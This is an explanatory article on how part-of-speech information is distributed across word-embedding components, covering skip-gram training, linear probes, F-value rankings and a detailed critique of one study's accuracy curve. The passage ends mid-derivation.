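# Where Part-of-Speech Information Sits in Word Embeddings

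## What does it mean for part of speech to sit in particular dimensions of an embedding?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, usually between 50 and 1,000 of them, that represents a word in a computer program. An algorithm sets the numbers from the contexts in which the word occurs across a large body of text, with no instruction in grammar. Even so, a very simple classifier can usually recover the word's part of speech, meaning its grammatical category such as noun or verb, from the list. Where in the list that information lies is less obvious. A single number, or component, might be high for nouns and low for verbs. Or every component might carry a faint trace of the distinction, so that only many of them together are enough to tell the two apart. Researchers speak of a concentrated encoding where a few components suffice to predict the label, and of a distributed one where it takes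 many. (Papers also call a component a dimension, a feature or, inside a neural network, a neuron.)

### From neighbouring words to vectors

Embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to linguists of the 1950s such as Harris and Firth, and illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, will guess that it is a leafy vegetable, because "spinach" occurs in similar sentences. The reader can also tell that "ongchoi" is a noun, because only a noun fits comfortably before "is superb over rice".

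In English, it is easy to infer a word's part of speech from its neighbours. Articles typically precede nouns and adverbs typically accompany verbs, as Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2016) note in *Redefining part-of-speech classes with distributional semantic models*. Ma and Vogel (2026), in *Part-of-Speech Context Vectors*, describe an early test on 40 million words of text, in which researchers counted the words within two positions of each target word and grouped target words with similar counts. Only 5% of the 1,000 most common words were placed in a group where another category predominated. Neighbours are a weaker guide in languages that mark grammar with endings. Levshina (2023), in *Word Classes in Corpus Linguistics*, cites a clustering of New Testament translations that put the Latin forms "manum" and "manu", both meaning "hand" but in different grammatical cases, into separate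 clusters.

The best-known way to turn neighbours into short vectors is skip-gram with negative sampling, one of the two algorithms in the 2013 word2vec software. It stores two vectors for every word, a word vector w for when the word is the target and a context vector c for when it is a neighbour of another word, and fills both with random numbers. For each target word in the text, it takes the words inside a small window, say two on either side, as real neighbours and draws some random words from the vocabulary as false ones. The score of a pair is the dot product c · w, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching components. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), converts that score into the probability that the neighbour is real. Training adjusts the vectors to make the loss −log σ(c · w) − Σ log σ(−n · w) small, where the sum runs over the context vectors n of the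 random words. Afterwards, most users keep only the word vectors or add each word's two vectors together.

Under the update rule, each real neighbour adds a small multiple of its context vector to the word vector, and each false neighbour subtracts a small multiple of its own. Words with similar neighbours therefore move in similar directions. Nouns share some of the same neighbours, so their vectors pick up grammatical information, but the rule doesn't reserve a dimension for nouns. Jurafsky and Martin remark that the dimensions of such vectors have no clear interpretation, whereas each dimension of a raw count vector is the number of times a certain neighbour occurred.

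Shorter context windows tend to group words by part of speech, and longer ones by topic. Jurafsky and Martin report that with a window of two words on each side, the nearest words to "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, are the names of other fictional schools. With five words on each side, the nearest are "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy".

Word2vec and its later extension fastText produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. FastText builds that vector by summing vectors for the word and its fragments, so an ending such as "-ly" can contribute directly. Contextual embeddings, such as those of the BERT family of language models, give a word a new vector for each occurrence. The difference matters a lot for part of speech. "Back" can be an adjective (a back seat), a noun (in the back), a verb (to back a bill) or an adverb, and a static embedding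 has only one vector for all these uses. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of the textbook, report that such ambiguous words make up only 14–15% of the vocabulary in two standard English collections but 55–67% of the words in running text.

### The labels

Most of the work on this question uses the seventeen Universal POS tags from Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates texts in many languages under one scheme.

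| Group | Tags, with English examples |
|---|---|
| Open classes | NOUN (cat), PROPN or proper noun (Colorado), VERB (draw), ADJ or adjective (young), ADV or adverb (slowly), INTJ or interjection (oh) |
| Closed classes | ADP or adposition (in), AUX or auxiliary (can), CCONJ or coordinating conjunction (and), DET or determiner (the), NUM or numeral (two), PART or particle (not), PRON or pronoun (she), SCONJ or subordinating conjunction (because) |
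| Other | PUNCT (punctuation), SYM or symbol (%), X (anything else) |

Open classes often gain new words, such as "iPhone" and "to fax" in English, while closed classes rarely do. Closed-class words are few, short and extremely frequent, so a vocabulary list is mostly nouns and verbs, while running text is full of determiners and prepositions. A classifier can therefore score very well on one and only moderately well on the other. The scheme also fits some languages better than others. Levshina finds that corpora outside the Indo-European family leave out more of the traditional categories, though many of those corpora are small. The Classical Chinese corpus has no adjectives because its compilers tag the equivalent words as verbs.

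Even in English, the boundaries between parts of speech are not always sharp. Participles behave like both verbs and adjectives, and "worth" in "not worth the effort" resembles both an adjective and a preposition. The British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, has special tags for undecided cases, which make up about 4.7% of its tags, excluding punctuation. Levshina's examples of real ambiguity include "developing countries", but most of the undecided tags are failures of the automatic tagger. For example, it failed to determine whether "mind" in "bearing in mind" was a noun or a verb.

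The boundaries between parts of speech are also fuzzy in embeddings. Milička, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech*, mapped word2vec vectors for five European languages and found clear clusters of nouns, verbs and adjectives, with other words spread between them. In English, "laugh" lies between noun and verb, "secret" between noun and adjective, and "integrated" between adjective and verb. Some of this overlap arises because a static embedding gives each word a single vector. "Laugh" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, and its vector has to average the two. Whatever the cause, no classifier should be expected to reach 100% accuracy, and some of its "errors" will be cases where the tagging manual's choice is debatable.

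### Reading a label off a vector

The standard tool is the probe, which Belinkov (2021) defines in *Probing Classifiers* as a classifier that learns to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. The researcher holds the vectors fixed, so the probe can use only the information they already contain.

The usual probe is logistic regression. To decide whether a word is a noun, it multiplies each component x of the embedding by a learned weight v and adds the products and a constant b (the bias) to get a score, z = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + b. The sigmoid turns z into a probability, and the probe labels the word a noun if that probability is above one half. With seventeen tags, it learns a list of weights and a bias for each tag and picks the tag with the highest score. Researchers like such a simple classifier because a probe is meant to measure how easy a property is to decode. *On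 the data requirements of probing* (2022) repeats a common worry that a large probe may "learn the task" itself, in which case its success reflects the probe's ability more than the vectors.

Accuracy is the share of words that the probe labels correctly, preferably words it did not train on. Accuracy alone can be misleading. If a test list has 60 nouns, 30 verbs and 10 conjunctions, a "probe" that ignores the embedding and always answers "noun" gets 60% right. This is the majority-class baseline, and a real probe's accuracy is meaningful only if it is higher.

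Guessing the most common class inflates the F-score less than it inflates accuracy. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the probe finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. The always-noun classifier has precision 0.6 and recall 1 on nouns, so its F1 is 0.75 there and 0 on verbs and conjunctions. Averaging the three classes with equal weight, which Jurafsky and Martin call macroaveraging, gives 0.25. For running text, a stronger baseline gives every word the tag it had most often in the training data. On English newspaper text, this baseline reaches about 92% accuracy, compared with about 97% for the best taggers and for people.

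### Four claims about one vector

Saying that part of speech "is in" an embedding can mean at least four things. A probe may be able to predict part of speech from the whole vector, from a few components, or from a few directions, where a direction is a weighted combination of components. Or the model may use part of speech in its own computation. An invented embedding of six words, with three components each, is enough to distinguish these meanings.

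| Word | Part of speech | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bread | noun | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| soup | noun | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| melody | noun | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| eat | verb | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| sing | verb | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| devour | verb | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A logistic regression on the whole vector can classify all six words correctly. With weights 2, −2 and 0 and no bias, it gives every noun a score of 2 and every verb a score of −2, which the sigmoid turns into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 of being a noun.

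No single component predicts part of speech well. The best cut-off on component 1 labels four of the six words correctly, and so does the best cut-off on component 2. Component 3 separates food from music and gets three right, no better than answering "noun" every time. Components 1 and 2 also rise with how common the word is, so "soup" and "eat" have the same value on component 1. Separating the nouns from the verbs takes both components together. In real embeddings, the gap between using one component and using them all can be far wider. In an experiment on the British National Corpus, Kutuzov and colleagues got an F-score of 0.98 from all 300 components and 0.22 from the best single one.

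Subtracting component 2 from component 1 gives 1 for every noun and −1 for every verb. A single direction therefore captures the whole distinction, although no single component does, and rotating the axes could align one of them with that direction. Part-of-speech information in this embedding is distributed across components but concentrated in one direction.

When a linear probe predicts part of speech well, the information it uses always lies in a few directions. A logistic regression for two classes depends on the embedding only through one weighted sum, so it needs only one direction. With seventeen tags, a linear probe needs at most sixteen, because subtracting one tag's weights from every tag's weights leaves the predicted tag unchanged and reduces that tag's own weights to zero. This holds even if the probe gives some weight to all 300 components of the embedding. The claim that part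 of speech sits in a few directions is interesting only when the number is well below sixteen, or when those directions carry little other information.

Milička and colleagues' maps place each word using three numbers, which a neural network with three further layers computes from all 100 components of the word's embedding. The network can bend the space as well as project it, so each number is a nonlinear function of the embedding, not a position along a single direction in it.

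These probe results don't show whether the model uses the distinction between nouns and verbs. For skip-gram, we can test this with the model's own score, the dot product of a word vector with a context vector. Suppose the context vector of "the" is (1, −1, 0). Then "bread" scores 1 and "eat" scores −1, so the model gives "the" a probability of 0.73 as a neighbour of "bread" and 0.27 as a neighbour of "eat", and the distinction affects its predictions. Suppose instead that every context vector has equal first and second components, like (1, 1, 0). "Bread" and "eat" both score 5 with this vector, and none of the model's predictions depend on which of them is a noun. The probe results are the same in both cases because the six word vectors are the same.

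### What hangs on the answer

Someone who reads the invented embedding one component at a time and labels component 1 "noun" will be wrong about "eat". Probes on modern language models carry a related risk, since a direction that works on one set of examples may be tracking something other than the intended property. *False Sense of Security* (2025) describes probes that detected malicious requests in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with 100% accuracy on familiar data but 16.5% on one unfamiliar collection.

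Where the information sits affects how much an embedding can be compressed for a program that needs only part-of-speech tags. If ten of 300 components contained the information, the program could store a thirtieth of the data. If a hundred contain it, the program has to store a third. If it lies along a few directions, the program can again store much less, but someone must first find those directions and compute the weighted sums of components for every word.

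A wrong answer to this question does the most damage when someone edits an embedding. Suppose a search engine should match words by topic and ignore grammar. In the invented embedding, setting component 1 to zero for every word loses some of the information about word frequency, and a probe on the remaining components can still label five of the six words correctly. Removing the direction "component 1 minus component 2" works better. Subtracting each vector's part along that direction turns both "bread" and "eat" into (2.5, 2.5, 1), and it preserves word frequency and the contrast between food and music.

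## What happened when the components of a skip-gram model were ranked by part of speech?

The two scores from the British National Corpus, 0.98 from all 300 components and 0.22 from the best single one, come from a paper in which Kutuzov and colleagues mainly wanted to find words that behave unlike the rest of their part of speech. They trained two skip-gram models, one on words joined to their tags and one on plain words. The ranking of components appears to come from the plain-word model, but the component they single out by eye comes from the tagged model.

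### The tagged model

The corpus holds about 98 million words, and two programs had already tagged each one with its part of speech. A manual check found that their precision was 0.96 and their recall 0.99. Kutuzov and colleagues replaced each word with its lemma, or dictionary form, and attached the tag to it, so "love" became two vocabulary entries, love_VERB and love_NOUN, each with its own vector. They trained skip-gram with 300 components, a window of two words on either side and ten negative samples for each real neighbour.

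They trained the probe, a logistic regression, to predict sixteen Universal tags (excluding punctuation) for the 10,000 most frequent words, roughly those that occur more than 500 times. A vocabulary list has so few closed-class words that a probe trained on it never predicts the small classes, so they repeated each word in proportion to its frequency, which gave 177,343 training rows. They used ten-fold cross-validation, testing on each tenth of the rows after training on the other nine. Accuracy and F-score were both 0.98.

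The repeated rows make that figure hard to trust. There is roughly one row for every 500 occurrences, so a word like "the" must fill thousands of rows, all with the same vector and label. If the rows were split into ten parts at random, even a word with only two rows would have the second in the training data nine times out of ten when the first was tested. The probe was then being tested on vectors it had been trained on. Keeping identical rows together would avoid most of this, but the paper doesn't describe the split, and Kutuzov and colleagues later call the result a training error.

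The usual remedy is to assign whole words, rather than single rows, to the parts of the split. The Python library scikit-learn provides *GroupKFold* for this. Milička and colleagues also kept all forms of a lemma on the same side of their split. As a result, some tags were often missing from one of their two networks, because closed classes have so few words.

The test on 17,000 rarer entries is a better guide to the probe's performance. These entries occur between 100 and 500 times, and the probe had never seen them. Its F-score was 0.91, and it got 1,741 of them wrong, about a tenth. Rarer words give skip-gram less text to learn from, so part of the drop is unrelated to repeated rows. The probe also scored 0.99 on the lemmas of a hand-annotated English treebank, but many of those lemmas were in its training list, and the score excluded the 27% of the treebank's distinct words that were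 missing from the model.

Even the 0.91 figure comes from an unusual kind of embedding, in which each vector represents a word's contexts under only one tag. The probe therefore never has to classify a word that is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The tags also come from programs that use neighbouring words to choose between the two readings, so the contexts of love_NOUN partly reflect which contexts the tagger associates with nouns.

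In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained skip-gram on English Wikipedia with and without part-of-speech tags, then compared the similarity of word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. With 100 components and a one-word window, tagging raised the correlation for verb pairs from 0.270 to 0.303 but barely changed it for the main set of noun pairs (0.427 to 0.423). Most of the gain for verbs disappeared when they averaged each word's tagged vectors into one, so results from a tagged model don't necessarily hold for an ordinary embedding, at least for verbs.

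Kutuzov and colleagues also tested the tagged vectors without a probe, using K-means clustering, which groups vectors by closeness without using labels. They compared sixteen clusters with the tags on two measures that give 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The adjusted Rand index was 0.52 and adjusted mutual information was 0.61. They call this very poor and explain that, without supervision, words cluster more by meaning than by grammar. The vectors do contain part-of-speech information, but it isn't the main factor in which words are close together.

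### The misclassified words

After Kutuzov and colleagues set aside foreign words and typing errors, there were 1,558 entries on which the probe and the corpus differed. About two thirds of them fall into six types.

| Tag in the corpus | Tag from the probe | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper noun | Noun | 347 | luftwaffe, stonehenge |
| Adjective | Noun | 313 | white-collar |
| Noun | Adjective | 190 | starboard, hypertext |
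| Numeral | Noun or proper noun | 97 | 1776, 1820s |
| Verb | Adjective | 57 | intertwine, disillusion |
| Noun | Numeral | 55 | £70, 33% |

Many of these disagreements are arguable. The names are mostly rare names of places and organisations, which probably tend to follow "the", as common nouns do. The probe still got 88% of proper nouns right. The verbs are used mainly in the passive, and "is indented" looks a lot like "is uneven". Of the "nouns" that the probe took for numerals, 90% are sums of money or percentages. The corpus tags "£50" as a noun but the year 1776 as a numeral, which seems inconsistent. This error occurred once on the English treebank, which splits "$1" into a symbol and a numeral.

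In one case the probe exposed a mistake in the corpus, which tags "plain", "clear" and "sharp" as adverbs about 600 times, mostly in clauses like "the author makes it plain that", where they are adjectives. In another, the corpus tags "immediately" as a subordinating conjunction because of sentences such as "Immediately, she lowered the gun", and the probe gave it a probability of about one half of being an adverb.

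A fair number of the errors occur where a word's use differs from its official label, and no set of components could remove those. How many is unclear, because Kutuzov and colleagues don't count the errors caused by the corpus and discuss only the ones they found interesting. One error, the tagging of "seeing" as an adverb with a probability of 0.3, looks like a plain guess.

### The plain-word model

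The tagged model cannot be used as a tagger because it needs a tagged word as input. Kutuzov and colleagues therefore retrained skip-gram on the same corpus using lemmas without tags, so that "love" had a single vector.

They trained the probe on lemmas from the treebank that occur at least ten times and have one dominant tag, though a word that is a noun 100 times and a verb 50 times still counts. This left 1,564 words, which they again repeated by frequency. Accuracy was 0.938 in cross-validation and 0.84 on the running text of the treebank's test portion. The second figure excludes 860 of the 21,759 test tokens because the model lacked their lemmas.

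The most-frequent-tag baseline is a more sensible upper limit for the 0.84 than 100%, because a static embedding can't separate the uses of a word like "back". The 0.84 also partly reflects words seen in training, since the most common words of the test text are bound to be in the training list. It is still a respectable result for a method that uses about 1,500 labelled words and an embedding trained only on which lemmas occur within two positions of each other, regardless of order. Kutuzov and colleagues suggest using the method for a first rough tagging in languages with little annotated text.

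They also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a word the tag of the training words closest to it. It did slightly worse, scoring 0.913 in cross-validation and 0.81 on the test tokens. They interpret this to mean that several particular components correspond to part of speech and the rest don't, because the nearest-neighbour method weights all components equally, while logistic regression can learn to give little weight to some.

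The gap between nearest neighbours and logistic regression does suggest that much of the distance between two vectors has nothing to do with grammar, but it doesn't show that particular components carry part-of-speech information. Rotating the embedding's axes would change every component but no distance, so the nearest neighbours would be the same. Logistic regression could rotate its weights with the axes and keep its score, so the gap would stay the same too.

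### Scoring each component with an F-value

Kutuzov and colleagues ranked all 300 components by F-value, a statistic from analysis of variance (ANOVA) that is unrelated to the F-score. It compares how far apart the group averages are with how much the values vary within each group.

Take one component and sort its values into g groups, one for each part of speech. Let nᵢ be the number of words in group i, x̄ᵢ the average of that group, x̄ the average of all n words, and xᵢⱼ the value for word j in group i. Then

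F = [ Σᵢ nᵢ(x̄ᵢ − x̄)² / (g − 1) ] ÷ [ Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)² / (n − g) ]

Suppose a component has the values 1, 2 and 3 for three nouns and 5, 6 and 7 for three verbs. The group averages are 2 and 6, and the overall average is 4. The numerator of F is [3 × (2 − 4)² + 3 × (6 − 4)²] / (2 − 1) = 24. Within each group, the squared distances from the average are 1, 0 and 1, so they total 4 across both groups. The denominator is 4 / (6 − 2) = 1, which gives F = 24/1 = 24.

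Suppose instead that the nouns have the values 1, 4 and 7 and the verbs 2, 5 and 8. The group averages are 4 and 5, and the overall average is 4.5, so the numerator of F is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. The squared distances from the group average are 9, 0 and 9 in each group, which add up to 36, so the denominator is 36/4 = 9. F is then 1.5/9, or about 0.17. The verbs are higher on average, but you can tell almost nothing about a word's group from its value.

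Software computes an F-value for each component separately. For example, scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_selection.f_classif* returns one F-value per column of a table. These values don't measure how well two components together separate parts of speech. In the invented embedding of six words, components 1 and 2 each have an F of only 1.5, but subtracting one from the other separates the nouns from the verbs perfectly.

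Repeating words by frequency can also distort the ranking, because copies of a word add rows to a group without adding variety. In the example with F = 0.17, entering the last verb, whose value is 8, eight times instead of once raises the verbs' average to 7.1. Most verb rows are then close to that average, and F rises to about 4.4, although the six words are the same. Kutuzov and colleagues write that they used the same training set for the ranking, and that set contained the repeated rows. If the ranking did use those rows, a component on which "the" happens to have an unusual value could rank high for determiners.

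### The accuracy curve

After ranking the components, they trained the probe on the top k for increasing values of k. Accuracy was 0.38 at k = 2 and 0.51 at k = 3, then rose smoothly until it was close to perfect. They found it hard to say where the accuracy curve levels off, but thought it might be near k = 100, and concluded that part-of-speech information is spread over at least a hundred components.

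They also considered the opposite reading, that components 31, 51 and 11, the three with the highest F-values, hold most of the information, since the jump from two components to three is the largest on the curve. They answered that three components are not enough, however important they are, because a probe with an accuracy of 0.51 can't tag words adequately.

That answer seems right, but the claim about a hundred components is much weaker, because the curve shows accuracy on the training words. Each added component gives the probe one more weight per tag to fit those words, so training accuracy tends to rise even if the component is random noise. With all 300 components and the bias, the probe has 301 weights for each tag and only 1,564 distinct words to fit, about five words per weight. The same model was nearly perfect on the training words, but its accuracy was 0.938 in cross-validation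 and 0.84 on test tokens (though ambiguous words account for some of that last drop). Memorising must therefore explain some of the later climb in the curve. It would also push the apparent plateau to the right, which makes part of speech look more spread out than it is.

The ranking used the training words too. Such a choice can badly mislead. In an example from scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, picking the 25 best-looking columns before setting the test data aside gives an accuracy of 0.76, far higher than it should be. The effect on the first few points of this curve is probably small, because there are only 300 components to choose from and every class contains frequent words. Three components leave little room for memorising, and any memorising would make 0.51 too high, so the conclusion that the top three are not enough still holds.

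It is harder to judge how bad 0.38 and 0.51 are, because Kutuzov and colleagues report no majority-class baseline. Any linear probe is also limited when it must choose among more than a dozen tags using only one, two or three numbers. Köhn (2015) proved in *What's in an Embedding?* that a linear classifier gives each class a single convex region of the space. If the vectors x and y both score higher for noun than for any other tag, so does every point on the straight line between them, because each point is a weighted average of x and y, and its scores are the same weighted average of theirs.

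With a single component, the space is a line and its convex regions are intervals, so the probe can give each of the sixteen tags at most one interval. A component could separate nouns from everything else very well and still do badly at this task, because it would not separate the other fifteen tags from each other. The 0.22 from the best single component of the tagged model is a fair measure of how well one number distinguishes sixteen tags, but it is much weaker evidence about whether nouns, or conjunctions, have a component of their own.

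A curve that levels off near 100 suggests that those hundred components are enough, but it doesn't show that "at least a hundred" are needed.

Word frequency complicates the number further. Xue and colleagues counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variation within each part of speech, using samples of equal size. Among words that occur at least 100,000 times, with a window of one word, the count was 134 for nouns, 112 for verbs and 55 for a mixed remainder of determiners, pronouns, numerals and the like. Among words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times, every class needed about the same number. These counts measure variation within a class, and nouns could vary along 134 directions yet differ from verbs along only one. Still, very common function words occupy a smaller part of the space than common nouns do, and repeating rows by frequency gives those function words a lot of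 weight, so a curve that counted each distinct word once might well level off at a different k.

### Component 94 and the conjunctions

One result in the paper suggests the opposite. For the tagged model, Kutuzov and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the words in each part of speech and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity was 0.81 for nouns and adjectives, 0.73 for determiners and pronouns, and 0.36 for auxiliaries and numerals. When they plotted the averages for coordinating and subordinating conjunctions, both had a sharp spike at component 94, and no other part of speech had such a spike. After examining the accuracy curve, they concluded that component 94 seems to be a solitary case.

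A spike in an average over few words deserves some caution, because averaging a dozen or so words preserves much more of their individual peculiarities than averaging thousands of nouns does. Still, coordinating and subordinating conjunctions are different words, so the same component would be unlikely to spike in both by chance.

The comparison with components 31, 51 and 11 is the more serious problem. The paper presents the curve after the plain-word model and uses "the same training and test set" for it, so those three components almost certainly belong to that model, while component 94 belongs to the tagged one. Swapping components 94 and 31 in every word vector and every context vector would leave all the dot products, and therefore all of skip-gram's predictions, unchanged. A component's number is therefore an arbitrary result of the training run, and component 94 of one model has no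 special relation to component 94 of another.

Other embeddings behave the same way. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (2019) studies the vectors inside Czech–English translation systems trained three times from different random starts. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original axes with new ones, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. After PCA, all three runs showed the same pattern of correlations with part of speech, with verbs towards one end of the first new axis and nouns towards the other, although the two ends were swapped in one run.

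The absence of component 94 from the plain-word model's top three is not evidence that the component was an isolated case. Testing that would require ranking the tagged model's components or searching the plain-word model for a conjunction component. Kutuzov and colleagues computed F-values for the tagged model to pick the single component that scored 0.22, but they don't report its number. It could be 94, since a component that marks only conjunctions would score poorly on sixteen tags, as this one did.

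How high such a component ranks also depends on how many rows each part of speech has, because the formula for F multiplies a group's distance from the overall average by its number of rows. Conjunctions are a tiny group in a list of distinct words but a large one when "and" fills thousands of rows.

Conjunctions may not be the only part of speech with directions of their own. Xue and colleagues took the 100 leading PCA directions of each part of speech and measured how much these sets overlap. Two random sets of 100 directions in a 300-dimensional space would score one third. Two random halves of the same class scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and two different classes scored between 0.22 and 0.50. In every class, the two halves overlapped more with each other than the class did with any other. Proper nouns stood furthest apart, and verbs, adjectives and adverbs were the closest to one another.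 However, these directions need not lie along a single axis. Component 94 may be rare because a direction specific to one class happened to line up with an axis.

### Whole vectors in seven languages

The high score from the full vector might be particular to the British National Corpus, which is one collection in one language. A year earlier, Köhn had asked a similar question for Basque, English, French, German, Hungarian, Polish and Swedish, without ranking any components. The experiment compared six ways of making embeddings, including skip-gram, with 10, 100 or 200 components. A linear classifier had to predict the part of speech of each word in a treebank from the word's vector alone. Other tasks were to predict the word's dependency label, its gender, case, number and tense where the language and the annotation had them, and the part of speech of its grammatical head.

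Köhn compared the results with a lower baseline, the majority class, and a rough ceiling, the most-frequent-tag baseline. The better embeddings came close to the ceiling on all tasks, and skip-gram predicted part of speech with 94.4% accuracy. So the full vector is a good predictor well beyond one English corpus. However, the treebank words are running text, and the same common words occur in the training and test data, so a probe that had only memorised them would also do well.

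The 94.4% was the same with a window of 5 words and a window of 11. An earlier experiment that Köhn cites sorted skip-gram vectors into 1,000 clusters and gave each cluster a tag. It reached 85.8% with a window of 5 and 81.1% with a window of 11. A wider window seems to change which words are close together but leave the parts of speech about as easy to separate with a linear probe. This fits the results on the British National Corpus, where k-means did poorly and the probe did well on the same vectors.

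Averaged over all tasks and languages, skip-gram vectors with 200 components and a window of 5 scored 80.69%. Vectors with 100 components scored 1.16 points lower, and those with 10 scored 22.92 points lower. The drop at 10 was especially large for part of speech and dependency labels. The small loss at 100 components is consistent with a plateau near 100, but the two numbers measure different things. A model trained with 100 components has to fit everything it learns into them, including topic and grammar, while the top 100 of 300 are selected from a model that had more room.

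One of the six methods lost much less of its score than the others when fewer components were used. It is a variant of skip-gram in which a word's neighbours are the words it depends on, or that depend on it, in the grammar of the sentence, whatever their distance. It scored 82.35% with 200 components and only 8.38 points less with 10. The number of components needed to capture part of speech therefore depends a good deal on what the embedding learned from, and the figure of about a hundred applies to ordinary skip-gram vectors with a two-word window, from one corpus and one ranking.

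## What can an accuracy curve prove?

An accuracy curve like the one Kutuzov and colleagues drew gives only an upper limit on how many components a linear probe needs to predict part of speech at a given accuracy. If the probe reaches 90% from the top 100 components of a ranking, then the smallest set that reaches 90% has at most 100 components. It might have 40, or 3, because the curve covers only one set of each size, the top components in the ranking.

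Suppose components 1 to 10 of an embedding are near-copies of one another, and each separates nouns from verbs. Component 11 separates adjectives from both, but slightly less cleanly, so its F-value is lower. Ranking by F-value puts the ten copies first. The accuracy curve then rises at k = 1, stays almost flat until k = 10 and jumps at k = 11. The three-way distinction therefore seems to take eleven components, although components 1 and 11 would be enough.

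Proving that s is larger than some number means trying every set up to that size. With 300 components there are 44,850 pairs, which a computer can test easily, and about 4.5 million triples, which would take half a day at a hundredth of a second each. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ sets of ten. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) points out that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. Even a greedy search, which adds the best remaining component at each step, would have to train about 38,000 probes to pick 50 of the 768 components in a BERT vector, and it could still miss the best 50.

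*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a method that finds the provably best set of k neurons for a linear classifier when k is small. To save time, it first keeps only the neurons whose averages differ most between the classes, and this can remove a neuron that helps only in combination with another. So a real lower bound is possible only for very small sets. The three top-ranked components in the 2016 experiment gave an accuracy of 0.51, but another three might do better.

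### What to compare the curve with

Training accuracy tends to rise with k even if the new components are noise, because a probe with k + 1 components can always match a probe with k by giving the new component a weight of zero. Accuracy can still dip occasionally, since logistic regression minimises a loss and not the number of errors. Even if all 300 components are noise, a linear probe with a bias can fit any assignment of two labels to 301 training words with 100% accuracy, unless the word vectors all happen to lie on one hyperplane.

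Training accuracy is informative when there are far more words than the probe can memorize. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) derives this for the case of two labels. N random binary labels contain N bits, so if a probe's weights can store only P bits, its accuracy must fall towards chance as N grows, unless the model's own parameters help fit the labels. The probe behind the 2016 curve had far too many weights for this argument to apply.

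On words outside the training list, a useless component adds noise to the probe's scores, so accuracy can fall as k grows. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues saw their own estimates fall after a certain number of components, although adding components to a set cannot reduce the true amount of information in it. They therefore report, for each set, the highest accuracy that any subset of it reached. They also train the probe, choose the components and compute the final score on three separate portions of each treebank.

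Their Latin results show why the curve also needs the majority-class baseline. Averaged over grammatical attributes, the probe was slightly more than 65% accurate on both fastText and BERT vectors, but always guessing the most common value would also have scored 65%.

The ranking needs its own baseline, such as a random order or the same ranking reversed. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compares seven orders of the 768 components of a multilingual BERT model: three rankings, each forwards and backwards, and a random order. It tests two kinds of probe on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In almost half of the combinations, every forward ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or reversed order than the other did with its own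 best ranking. Most of the part-of-speech cases were in this second group. The stronger probe in these cases modelled each class as a bell-shaped distribution. Antverg and Belinkov found signs that it was memorising individual words, which helps with part of speech because closed classes have so few members.

Comparing curves from different probes partly compares the probes themselves. When the probe is the same, the gap between the forward and random curves at the same k measures how much the ranking contributes. Unlike the forward curve, the reversed curve can show that the top-ranked components are unnecessary. If the bottom 200 of 300 components reach the target, none of the top 100 is necessary, however high their F-values. There is no random or reversed curve to compare with the 2016 curve.

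Random sets of neurons can do surprisingly well in large language models. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ranked the neurons of three models with seven or eight billion parameters by how strongly each neuron predicts that the model is about to state a falsehood. With thousands of neurons, random sets were competitive with the selected ones, and the ranking helped mainly when the probe used very few. They infer that the signal is spread over many neurons.

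### Many tags on one line

A single component must do badly at a task with many tags, because a linear probe can give each tag only one interval of the component's values. How badly depends on how far apart the tags' averages are. Suppose sixteen equally common tags have values on a component that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and all sixteen averages lie within a stretch of length R. The best guess at each value is the tag whose curve is highest there, so the best possible accuracy is the area under the upper outline of the sixteen curves, divided by 16. The outline is never higher than 0.4, the peak of a standard bell curve, so the stretch contributes at most 0.4R to the area. The tails on either side add at most 1 in total. Accuracy is therefore at most (1 + 0.4R)/16.

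With R = 4, that is 0.16. Yet the same component separates the two outermost tags with 98% accuracy. To reach 90% on all sixteen, the tag averages would have to span more than 33 standard deviations, which is unlikely in any ordinary embedding. One component is therefore almost mathematically certain to score low on the sixteen-way task.

Plotting a separate curve for each tag avoids the problem. Each probe then predicts only whether a word has that tag, for example whether it is a conjunction. The majority-class baseline matters even more in this case, because if 4% of the words are conjunctions, a probe that always predicts "no" is 96% accurate.

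### A hundred weak components

Even a perfectly measured two-class accuracy curve, with no overfitting and a fair baseline, does not settle what "distributed" means. Suppose there are equal numbers of nouns and verbs, and each embedding has 100 components. On every component, nouns average +0.2 and verbs −0.2, and individual words vary around those averages following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, independently across components. The noun and verb distributions overlap heavily on each component. The best cut-off on a single component is zero, which puts a noun on the correct side with probability Φ(0.2) = 0.58, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

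The best probe for k of these components weights them equally, because they are equally informative. The sum of the k values averages +0.2k for nouns and −0.2k for verbs, and its standard deviation is √k because the noise is independent. Each class average is therefore 0.2k/√k = 0.2√k standard deviations from zero, and the probe's accuracy is Φ(0.2√k).

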